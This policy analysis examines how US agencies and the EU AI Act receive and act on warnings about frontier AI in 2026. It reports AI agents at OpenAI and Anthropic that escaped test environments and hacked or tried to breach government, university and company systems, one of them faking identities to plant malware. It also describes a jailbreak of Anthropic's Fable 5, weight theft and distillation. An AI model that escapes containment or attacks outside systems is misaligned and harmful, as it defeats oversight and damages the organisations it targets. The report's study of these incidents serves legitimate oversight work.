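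Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed more escapes in August, including one in which an agent faked identities to plant malicious software. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, noted in its newsletter that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of at least four more OpenAI incidents, in which agents hacked or tried to break into government and university websites. When the target is a civilian federal website, CISA has a clear role in defending it, but that role does not extend to supervising the company testing the agent.

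### A thief copies a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. If someone stole the weights, the developer's security staff might notice first. If they missed it, the NSA or another intelligence agency might learn of the theft from a foreign government's communications, and would then have to decide whether to tell the developer and the FBI.

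The theft of a model's weights fits American law better than a model's escape does, because a person deliberately broke in. The FBI would investigate the intrusion, and prosecutors could use the hacking and fraud laws listed in section 4 of the order. But the three state laws do not clearly require a developer to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, and Arnold and Llerena think they should. By the time stolen weights cause harm, copies may exist in many places, and no agency can order a foreign government to delete them.

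Agencies might also disagree about what to do after a model is stolen. An intelligence agency might want to watch how a foreign government used the model, while the FBI wanted to make arrests and the developer wanted to warn its customers. Each course is defensible, but they are hard to combine. Sales describes a similar conflict over an imaginary spy at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom the CIA would want to mislead and the FBI would want to prosecute. The memorandum brings intelligence agencies and developers together to prevent thefts, but its public text does not specify who decides what to do after one.

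A foreign developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The White House science office has accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of doing this through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities*. Each developer sees only the accounts on its own service, so detecting a campaign against several developers depends on sharing information. The memorandum lists distillation among the attacks that agencies should help willing companies resist.

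### The National Cyber Director

Congress created the National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy from inside the White House. Earlier presidents had used a cybersecurity coordinator, but the first Trump administration abolished the job in 2018. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) describes this history and notes that the president's budget would keep the director's office at 85 staff while cutting its funding by $3 million.

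The director has many duties and few ways to make an agency comply. Frazier quotes two analysts who warned at the start that Congress had conferred "functions and responsibilities but few authorities" beyond those of the president. The director's influence therefore depends mostly on the president's confidence. The Daily Herald described the current director, Sean Cairncross, as having "broad oversight but limited power". Under the executive order, other officials consult him on the clearinghouse and on the NSA's designation, and under the memorandum he reviews the joint security strategy, but he does not lead any of this work.

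Frazier argued that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had done more than Cairncross to shape the government's response to Mythos. Horizon's guide reports that Cairncross's office led much of the drafting of the order. Both accounts could be true, because an office can draft an order without deciding what happens to it. Neither Cairncross nor Bessent had advance notice when Trump abruptly postponed signing an earlier version, which supports Krasner's point that presidents are more than one player among many.

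Frazier wants Congress to give the National Cyber Director a mandate for cyber strategy like the one the US trade representative has for trade. By law, the trade representative has "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating how agencies carry it out. The director would also get more authority over how agencies spend money on cyber strategy. These powers would help most after a theft of model weights, when someone has to choose between the FBI's plans and those of the intelligence agencies. They would help less with an escaped AI agent, because the director still could not require a company to report the escape or stop a test. A biological danger would fall largely outside the director's job.

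Days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a different arrangement. Their bill would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors and would create a post there to oversee AI security, according to a Reuters report posted by Lieu's office. The official in that post would work in the same department as CAISI's testers and BIS's export control staff, but would have to win the cooperation of the NSA and the FBI without holding a White House position.

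## The 2026 dispute over which US agency should evaluate frontier AI

CAISI had been testing frontier models since 2024, but few people in Washington cared who did this work until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic thought the model was too good at hacking to release to the public. Officials in at least four parts of the government then argued over who should examine such models and how thoroughly. CAISI lost two directors and much of its independence during the dispute, though it apparently kept testing models.

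### The May agreements and the rival plan

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was the first director to leave. The White House removed him in April, four days into the job, partly because it disliked Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall replaced him.

On May 5, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Within days, CAISI took the announcement off its website. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* reports that the White House asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. The agreements themselves seem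 to remain in place.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, proposed a large evaluation centre in the office of the director of national intelligence. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described an administration sharply split over the idea. One source called the argument between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight".

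Commerce officials argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies did the testing, and that other countries would see safety tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The first objection was serious because no law required developers to hand over their models. Some officials also told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

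The case for the intelligence agencies rested on their expertise. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so its staff can judge whether an attack devised by a model would work on a real target. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the agency early access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) similarly thought the intelligence agencies should contribute but not be responsible for all evaluations, because the NSA is not the right agency to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

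Neither argument required the other side to stop testing, and the NSA was already working with CAISI. But the two sides could not so easily share the role of main contact for the companies, which would also give the agency that held it the first look at new models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more concerned about speed. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that banks had warned that advanced models could endanger critical systems, including the Federal Reserve network they use to send one another money. Bessent thought Cairncross was responding too slowly. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, called the result a "turf clash".

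Other people close to President Trump did not want any agency to gain much power over new models. The best known was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until earlier that year and still had influence with him.

### The order Trump withdrew and the one he signed

Trump was due to sign the executive order on May 21, in front of technology executives. The draft would have let the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies test new models for 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Cairncross would have designed the voluntary framework for dealing with developers, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

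Trump called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him within the previous day. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source saying that the president "just hates regulation". According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks warned him that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Frazier adds that Sacks called the order unnecessary because companies already cooperated with the government, and that CAISI's testing agreements were among his examples. CAISI had just been required to stop advertising the latest of those agreements.

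Trump said publicly that he postponed signing the order because he did not like "certain aspects" of it and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

The order Trump signed on June 2 cut the 90 days to 30 and required only that Cairncross be consulted. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questioned why the Treasury should lead the new clearinghouse for software flaws when much of the government's cyber expertise lay elsewhere. CAISI got no role of its own, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to discuss this, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

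At a public hearing, a congressman asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin why CISA, which is part of his department, was not running the clearinghouse. Mullin replied that criminals mostly use AI for financial gain and that he was "very comfortable" with Bessent in charge, FedScoop reported. His answer is weak evidence against the idea that every department was guarding its territory, since a cabinet member has little room to criticize the president's order in public.

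### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gold's sources said CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies.

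Security could justify the first restriction, because a detailed account of how a model hacks might help criminals. It is a poor reason for the second, excluding CAISI staff from meetings, because CAISI had agreements to test some models in classified settings and its staff could presumably discuss confidential information with colleagues without making it public. The exclusion looks more like an attempt to control who spoke for the government on AI. The reporting does not make clear whether rivals in other agencies wanted this or the White House just wanted the government to present a single position.

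Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together. He also pointed out that secrecy would keep useful findings from businesses. For example, CAISI had published tests showing security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which gave American businesses a reason to avoid them.

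### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and told Anthropic. Luck played a part in what followed, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a June 11 call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. He stressed that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too. At least five more companies called senior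 officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy tells White House officials about the jailbreak, then Bessent |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12, soon after 5 p.m. | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposes export controls |
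| June 12, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic takes both models offline |
| July 1 | The models return |

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use the two models. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no good way to tell which users were foreign, so it blocked everyone from using the models.

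The Commerce Department has often sent private letters of this kind to companies selling chips to China, but never one so broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department probably relied on its power to control exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that anyone could use online.

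The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they did not review this decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

The warning therefore took about a day to get from a company to the Treasury Secretary and prompt an order from a different department, whereas news of al-Mihdhar's visa took 19 months to reach FBI headquarters. Agencies' rivalry over AI did not slow this warning, though it may have slowed others.

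The comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it was, because some officials had already made up their minds. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But the episode had damaged trust, and Jassy's call may have given the NSA an opportunity to get the controls it already wanted. That would fit what Kessler told the committee, that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

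### Whether the alarm was justified

Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and fairly simple, and that people could get the same results from other models. It argued that no company could release a new model under the standard the government had applied. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders ask every day. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

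Officials maintained that the jailbreak exposed dangerous hacking abilities and that rival models had not reached the same level. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access. The two sides also disagree about how much notice Anthropic got. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said the 1 p.m. call gave no details of the threat.

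Someone could easily have tested part of this dispute by trying Amazon's method on several other public models and comparing the results. Similar results would have meant that withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody; otherwise, Anthropic's main defence would have failed. CAISI was the obvious agency to ask, and when members of Congress pressed Kessler on who had assessed the model, he said the job belonged to CAISI. According to Transformer, CAISI did test the model a few days before the shutdown, and Fall was briefed on its abilities, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Because CAISI's reports are no longer public, outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

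Officials had some reason to believe Amazon over Anthropic. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if officials took the warning seriously, whereas Anthropic had an interest in playing it down. The other companies' calls are harder to assess, because nobody has publicly named those companies or said whether they had tested the model themselves or competed with Anthropic.

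An earlier dispute may have mattered too. In February, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Some observers suspected that the export controls continued that dispute. The best available comparison is OpenAI, which had no such conflict with the department. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to release its newest model only to approved partners, and OpenAI complied despite objecting. So the government restrained both companies, though it made a request to OpenAI and issued a legal order to Anthropic. Because OpenAI complied, there is no way to know whether a refusal would have brought an order too.

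Acting on an unconfirmed warning is easier to defend if the action can be undone. In this case, the Commerce Department partly lifted the controls fairly soon, after about two and a half weeks of talks with Anthropic. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had pressed the department to work with the company. The shutdown was still disruptive, since the model had been available to hundreds of millions of people by Anthropic's account.

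It may also have changed how companies will behave. Kessler said that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process in the June order. That should encourage some of them to show their models to the government early, but a developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has another reason not to disclose it.

### The task force and the move towards the White House

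Fall resigned in the summer, three months after he took over. A Commerce official says in Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, was not convinced. He cited reports that the White House had ousted both directors, and asked Lutnick to explain (Khanna, 2026). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, became acting director.

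By September the Commerce Department was also competing with Kratsios's science office, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). The two jointly ran a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. Kratsios ran the first day, when Musk, Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis appeared by video. Lutnick ran the second, and made a point of telling Axios that his guests had come in person. Kratsios said "We're one team", and a White House spokesperson called the story "fake news".

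On October 4, Trump named the leaders of an AI task force, officially called the Super Intelligence Force after the administration's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair, and the vice chairs come from the Pentagon, the federal personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission. The group had 120 days to make recommendations. One of the vice chairs, Scott Kupor, said the group might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). He opposed fixed rules, arguing that they would soon be out of date.

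Cairncross's plan in May would have put the new evaluation centre in Clayton's office. Clayton now coordinated AI policy for the whole government, but the Commerce Department still managed the model reviews, so the intelligence agencies had not quite won.

CAISI was nevertheless moving away from the Commerce Department. The White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him.

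In November, two former officials described the new arrangement as informal, ABC News reported. Critics feared that the White House might soften or bury findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that the centre would gain money and attention from being closer to the president. Both could happen. Testers who answer to the White House can warn top officials quickly, but they may hesitate to send a warning that the White House does not want. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, though a change would be hard to detect while the centre publishes nothing.

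On December 3, the task force agreed on a timetable with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By the end of the year, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Stan lists no Commerce Department officials at the meeting. After seven months of argument over which agency should evaluate frontier models, some of the checking was going to private firms chosen by the developers.

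### How much of this was about turf

The evidence for a turf war is thinner than the number of articles suggests. The phrase "knife fight" came from one anonymous person quoted in the Washington Post, and Uren and The Next Web repeated it. Most of the other accounts of quarrels also come from unnamed officials, who may have been involved in them. The people who spoke on the record mostly denied any conflict, but they would have done so even if there was one.

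The agencies probably wanted control over the government's dealings with the country's most important companies more than they wanted CAISI's money. CAISI had roughly 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, which is tiny for a federal agency.

Some of the conduct does look like guarding turf. Commerce officials resisted losing the work to the intelligence agencies. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. But he had also proposed giving the evaluation centre to an office that was not his own. And if Lutnick did offer to share control of CAISI in April, as his own department claims, he was not acting as if he wanted sole control.

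Part of the dispute was over policy rather than turf. Sacks had no agency to defend, and he would have feared a licensing system whoever did the testing. Views also differed within departments. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, wanted export controls, while Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was wary of regulation that might slow companies down, according to Curi. Yet a White House official quoted by TechCentral.ie placed Michael among the "hawks" who worried most about misuse of AI. He may have held both views, but either way his opinions would have been hard to predict from his job.

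This does not explain the quarrel between Commerce officials and the supporters of the intelligence agencies, because both wanted the government to test models. Both sides had good arguments about trust and skill, but each side's arguments also served its own interests. One way to test whether Commerce officials were sincere would have been to propose a civilian testing centre in another department. If they were worried only about keeping companies' trust, they should have been willing to accept it. Nobody seems to have proposed this to them, although some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department.

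Personal influence best explains the route Amazon's warning took. Bessent did not oversee AI testing, but companies trusted him, so the White House sent Jassy to him. Frazier and a colleague call this way of making decisions "Governance by Phone Call". It was fast, but it depended on who was calling. A researcher at a small security company who found the same jailbreak would not have had a call with the White House already scheduled. The researcher could have approached CAISI, but it was under orders to keep its distance from other agencies.

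Trump himself made the biggest decision, to withdraw the May order. He did not want to slow the industry, which probably explains the cut from 90 days to 30. He showed much less interest in which agency did the testing, and he put no one in charge of coordinating the whole effort until October, which left the agencies free to compete for the job.

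## Who receives and acts on systemic-risk warnings under the EU AI Act

While American agencies were competing to examine frontier models in 2026, the European Union already had a law that named one enforcer. The AI Act, passed in 2024, puts the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. National regulators in the 27 member states are responsible for most of the products that companies build on those models. A warning about a model may therefore start with a national regulator that has no power over the model's developer, and have no effect until it reaches the AI Office.

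### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products other companies build on it.

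The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists examples of systemic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission is reviewing that threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

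Under this definition, a fault unrelated to the model's most advanced abilities could harm people in many countries without clearly being a systemic risk.

### Two routes for reporting an incident

Article 55 covers developers of models with systemic risk. They must report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The article sets no number of days and does not explain when telling a national authority is appropriate. By the Act's definition, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of these:

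- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or as a safety part in a medical device. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, reports to the national regulator that checks products on sale (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident happened. The provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other incidents. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted.

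The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious-incident reports as an early warning system for national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the guidance did not address the similar duty in Article 55. The academic article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act as vague about when an incident is serious, and questions whether everyone will interpret the threshold the same way.

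Some providers now report to the AI Office instead. Under Article 75, as amended in July 2026, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It must promptly pass incident reports to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system from a company represented in Ireland injures someone in Portugal, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75 does not mention the Portuguese one.

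### Alerts from the scientific panel

A scientific panel of independent experts can also warn the AI Office. Article 90 allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts, give its reasons and name a contact at the developer. The Commission may use its powers to investigate after informing the European AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives.

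The panel "may" send an alert and the Commission "may" respond, but neither is required to. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces a firmer passage from the Act's preamble, in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital explains a law and does not by itself create a duty. Article 90 also does not require the Commission to tell the panel why it has decided not to act, although a duty to answer would suit disputed warnings.

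The panel's warnings should still be hard to discount. Most of its 60 members work in academia, and like the university in the pipeline example, they have no jurisdiction to gain. But they depend on the Commission for reappointment after 24 months, so a member who wants another term might hesitate to embarrass it.

### What the Commission can do

Under Article 88 of the EU AI Act, only the Commission may supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Since August 2, 2026, it has had these powers:

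- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer.
- Article 92 lets it test a model, or appoint outside experts to do so, and demand the access they need.
- Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

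National authorities cannot use these powers, but they can ask for help. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days under Article 75 to supply whatever information the Office considers relevant. If an authority suspects a provider that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to step in. The Office has up to four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. Article 88 allows an authority to ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but sets no deadline for a reply.

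### A dosing error in a hospital

Suppose a Portuguese company sells hospitals a program that reads doctors' notes and suggests drug doses. The program runs on an American developer's general-purpose model, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. A dose a thousand times too high seriously injures a patient in Portugal. The company's engineers find that the model sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams in long notes. Companies in a dozen other countries sell hospital software built on the same model. Suppose also that the Act's high-risk rules already apply to medical devices, although they will not until August 2028.

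The hospital reports the injury to the company, which reports it to Portugal's medical device regulator under medical device law. The company doesn't report it under the AI Act because Article 73 limits the Act's reports about such devices to breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids duplicate reports, but it also keeps the injury out of the AI Act's reporting system. Article 73 also requires national authorities to notify the Commission of "any serious incident", and it is unclear whether that includes an injury they learned about under another law.

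The American developer would have to tell the AI Office once it knew. But neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires the Portuguese company to inform the developer. The company would probably complain about the fault to get it fixed, but it might switch to another model instead.

Each organisation holds different evidence. The hospital has the patient's records, the company has its instructions to the model and a log of the answers, and the developer has the test results. The developer may also be the only one able to check whether other customers' software makes the same mistake. Article 53 of the Act requires the developer to keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, but it may not cover a fault the developer had not noticed.

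Portugal's regulator can take the dosing program off the Portuguese market, but only the Commission can require the American developer to fix its model. This would be true even if the developer also sold the dosing program, because Article 75 leaves products such as medical devices with national authorities.

| Point in the case | How each could wait for the other | How both could claim the case |
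|---|---|---|
| Reporting the injury | The Portuguese regulator assumes the developer will tell the AI Office; the developer assumes the regulator has done so | Little reason to compete |
| Finding the cause | The regulator needs information about the model before it can blame the model; the AI Office wants evidence against the model before it investigates | Both ask the developer for documents and run their own tests |
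| Deciding who must fix it | The regulator calls it a fault in the model; the AI Office says the company should have checked the doses | The regulator orders changes to the program while the AI Office negotiates changes to the model |
| Protecting other hospitals | National regulators expect the Commission to act for everyone; the Commission expects each of them to withdraw unsafe products | Regulators in several countries order different fixes |

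The wait over the cause resembles the circular rule that kept the FDIC from Washington Mutual's loan files. The Portuguese regulator would be better off than the FDIC because it would only need to show that it had made all appropriate efforts to get the information. The AI Office would then have to answer within 30 days. But the AI Office decides what is relevant, so it could send less than the regulator needs. An investigator who suspected rivalry could compare what the AI Office supplied about models it was also investigating with what it supplied about other models.

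Deciding who must fix the fault is harder because the AI Office would have a good-faith reason to hold back. The fault can spread through many products, but confusing two units is not obviously specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". If the fault is not a systemic risk, the Commission has a weaker case for ordering a fix. Meanwhile, the Portuguese regulator could be right that no change to the dosing program would make the model reliable.

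### What was in place by late 2026

Much of this system was not yet operating. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27. It postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and for those in products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter and nominally began in August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so it is doubtful whether any provider has to report yet. If the Portuguese patient had been injured in late 2026, the AI Office would probably have learned of it only from the developer.

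The Omnibus also cites the late establishment of national authorities as a reason for the delay. Member states were supposed to designate these authorities by August 2, 2025. Where a state has not appointed a regulator, reports have nowhere to go, and rivalry between regulators is not the cause.

The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's jurisdiction, giving it exclusive power over systems built by a model's developer or by another company in the same group, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include critical infrastructure, courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and banks. The stated reason for them is to leave some sectors to their existing supervisors. National governments may also have wanted to keep these sensitive areas for themselves, but that can't be established from the text alone.

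For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. It must inform the national authority before an inspection. Article 75 also requires it to give notice before taking a system off that country's market. These duties reduce the risk that the two regulators will take conflicting action.

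Article 75a could cause trouble by restricting the AI Office to using information collected under it only for the purposes of the AI Act. If the Office inspected the American developer's own chatbot and found the confusion over micrograms, a cautious official might conclude that telling a medical device regulator was illegal, much as FBI staff misread the wall before September 2001. But the article lets the Office share some of its findings with national AI authorities, so the official could often find a lawful way to pass the information on.

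The AI Office had more than 140 staff by June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds. The AI Office is much larger than CAISI, but it has more to do, and the Omnibus added to its work. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should give the office adequate money and people, but this provision is in a recital and depends on the EU's budget.

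The European Commission appointed the scientific panel's members on June 1, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On October 9, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* web page, last updated in November, mentions the meeting but no qualified alert. The AI Office would have learned little from an alert about those incidents, though an alert would have made inaction harder to defend.

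### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first important case concerns the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations. On July 31, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, officials said they were talking to both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

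In September, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers to question selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

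OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers that had received requests from the Commission by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it considered them insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the Commission asked developers about outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

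The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hacked any organisation based in the EU. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

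The AI Office therefore took about four months after gaining its powers to start deciding whether to investigate. That would be too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but less slow for a legal case about a past attack.

### Whether the Act covers tests

The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that another provision excludes research from the Act's scope. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the escapes because they happened during tests. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also describes legal experts' doubts about how far the EU's powers extend, and notes that Google disclosed a similar incident in September.

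People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. The companies could reply that an unreleased prototype does not meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, so Article 55 does not apply to it.

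An exemption for models that have not yet reached the market may apply to one model but not another. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the hacking, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part. If Sol was already on the European market, the exemption would not obviously protect it.

A company's internal use of a model could also bring the model under the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. So a company that used a powerful unreleased model to write its own software might have to follow the rules. It is less clear that letting a model attack a simulated network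 counts as putting a system into service.

The exemption is sensible because developers have to test a model for dangerous abilities to find out whether it has them, and a law that punished every test that went wrong would discourage testing. A fine could also make the next company slower to disclose an escape. But if the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers over a model begin when the developer puts it on the market, and these agents did their damage during tests.

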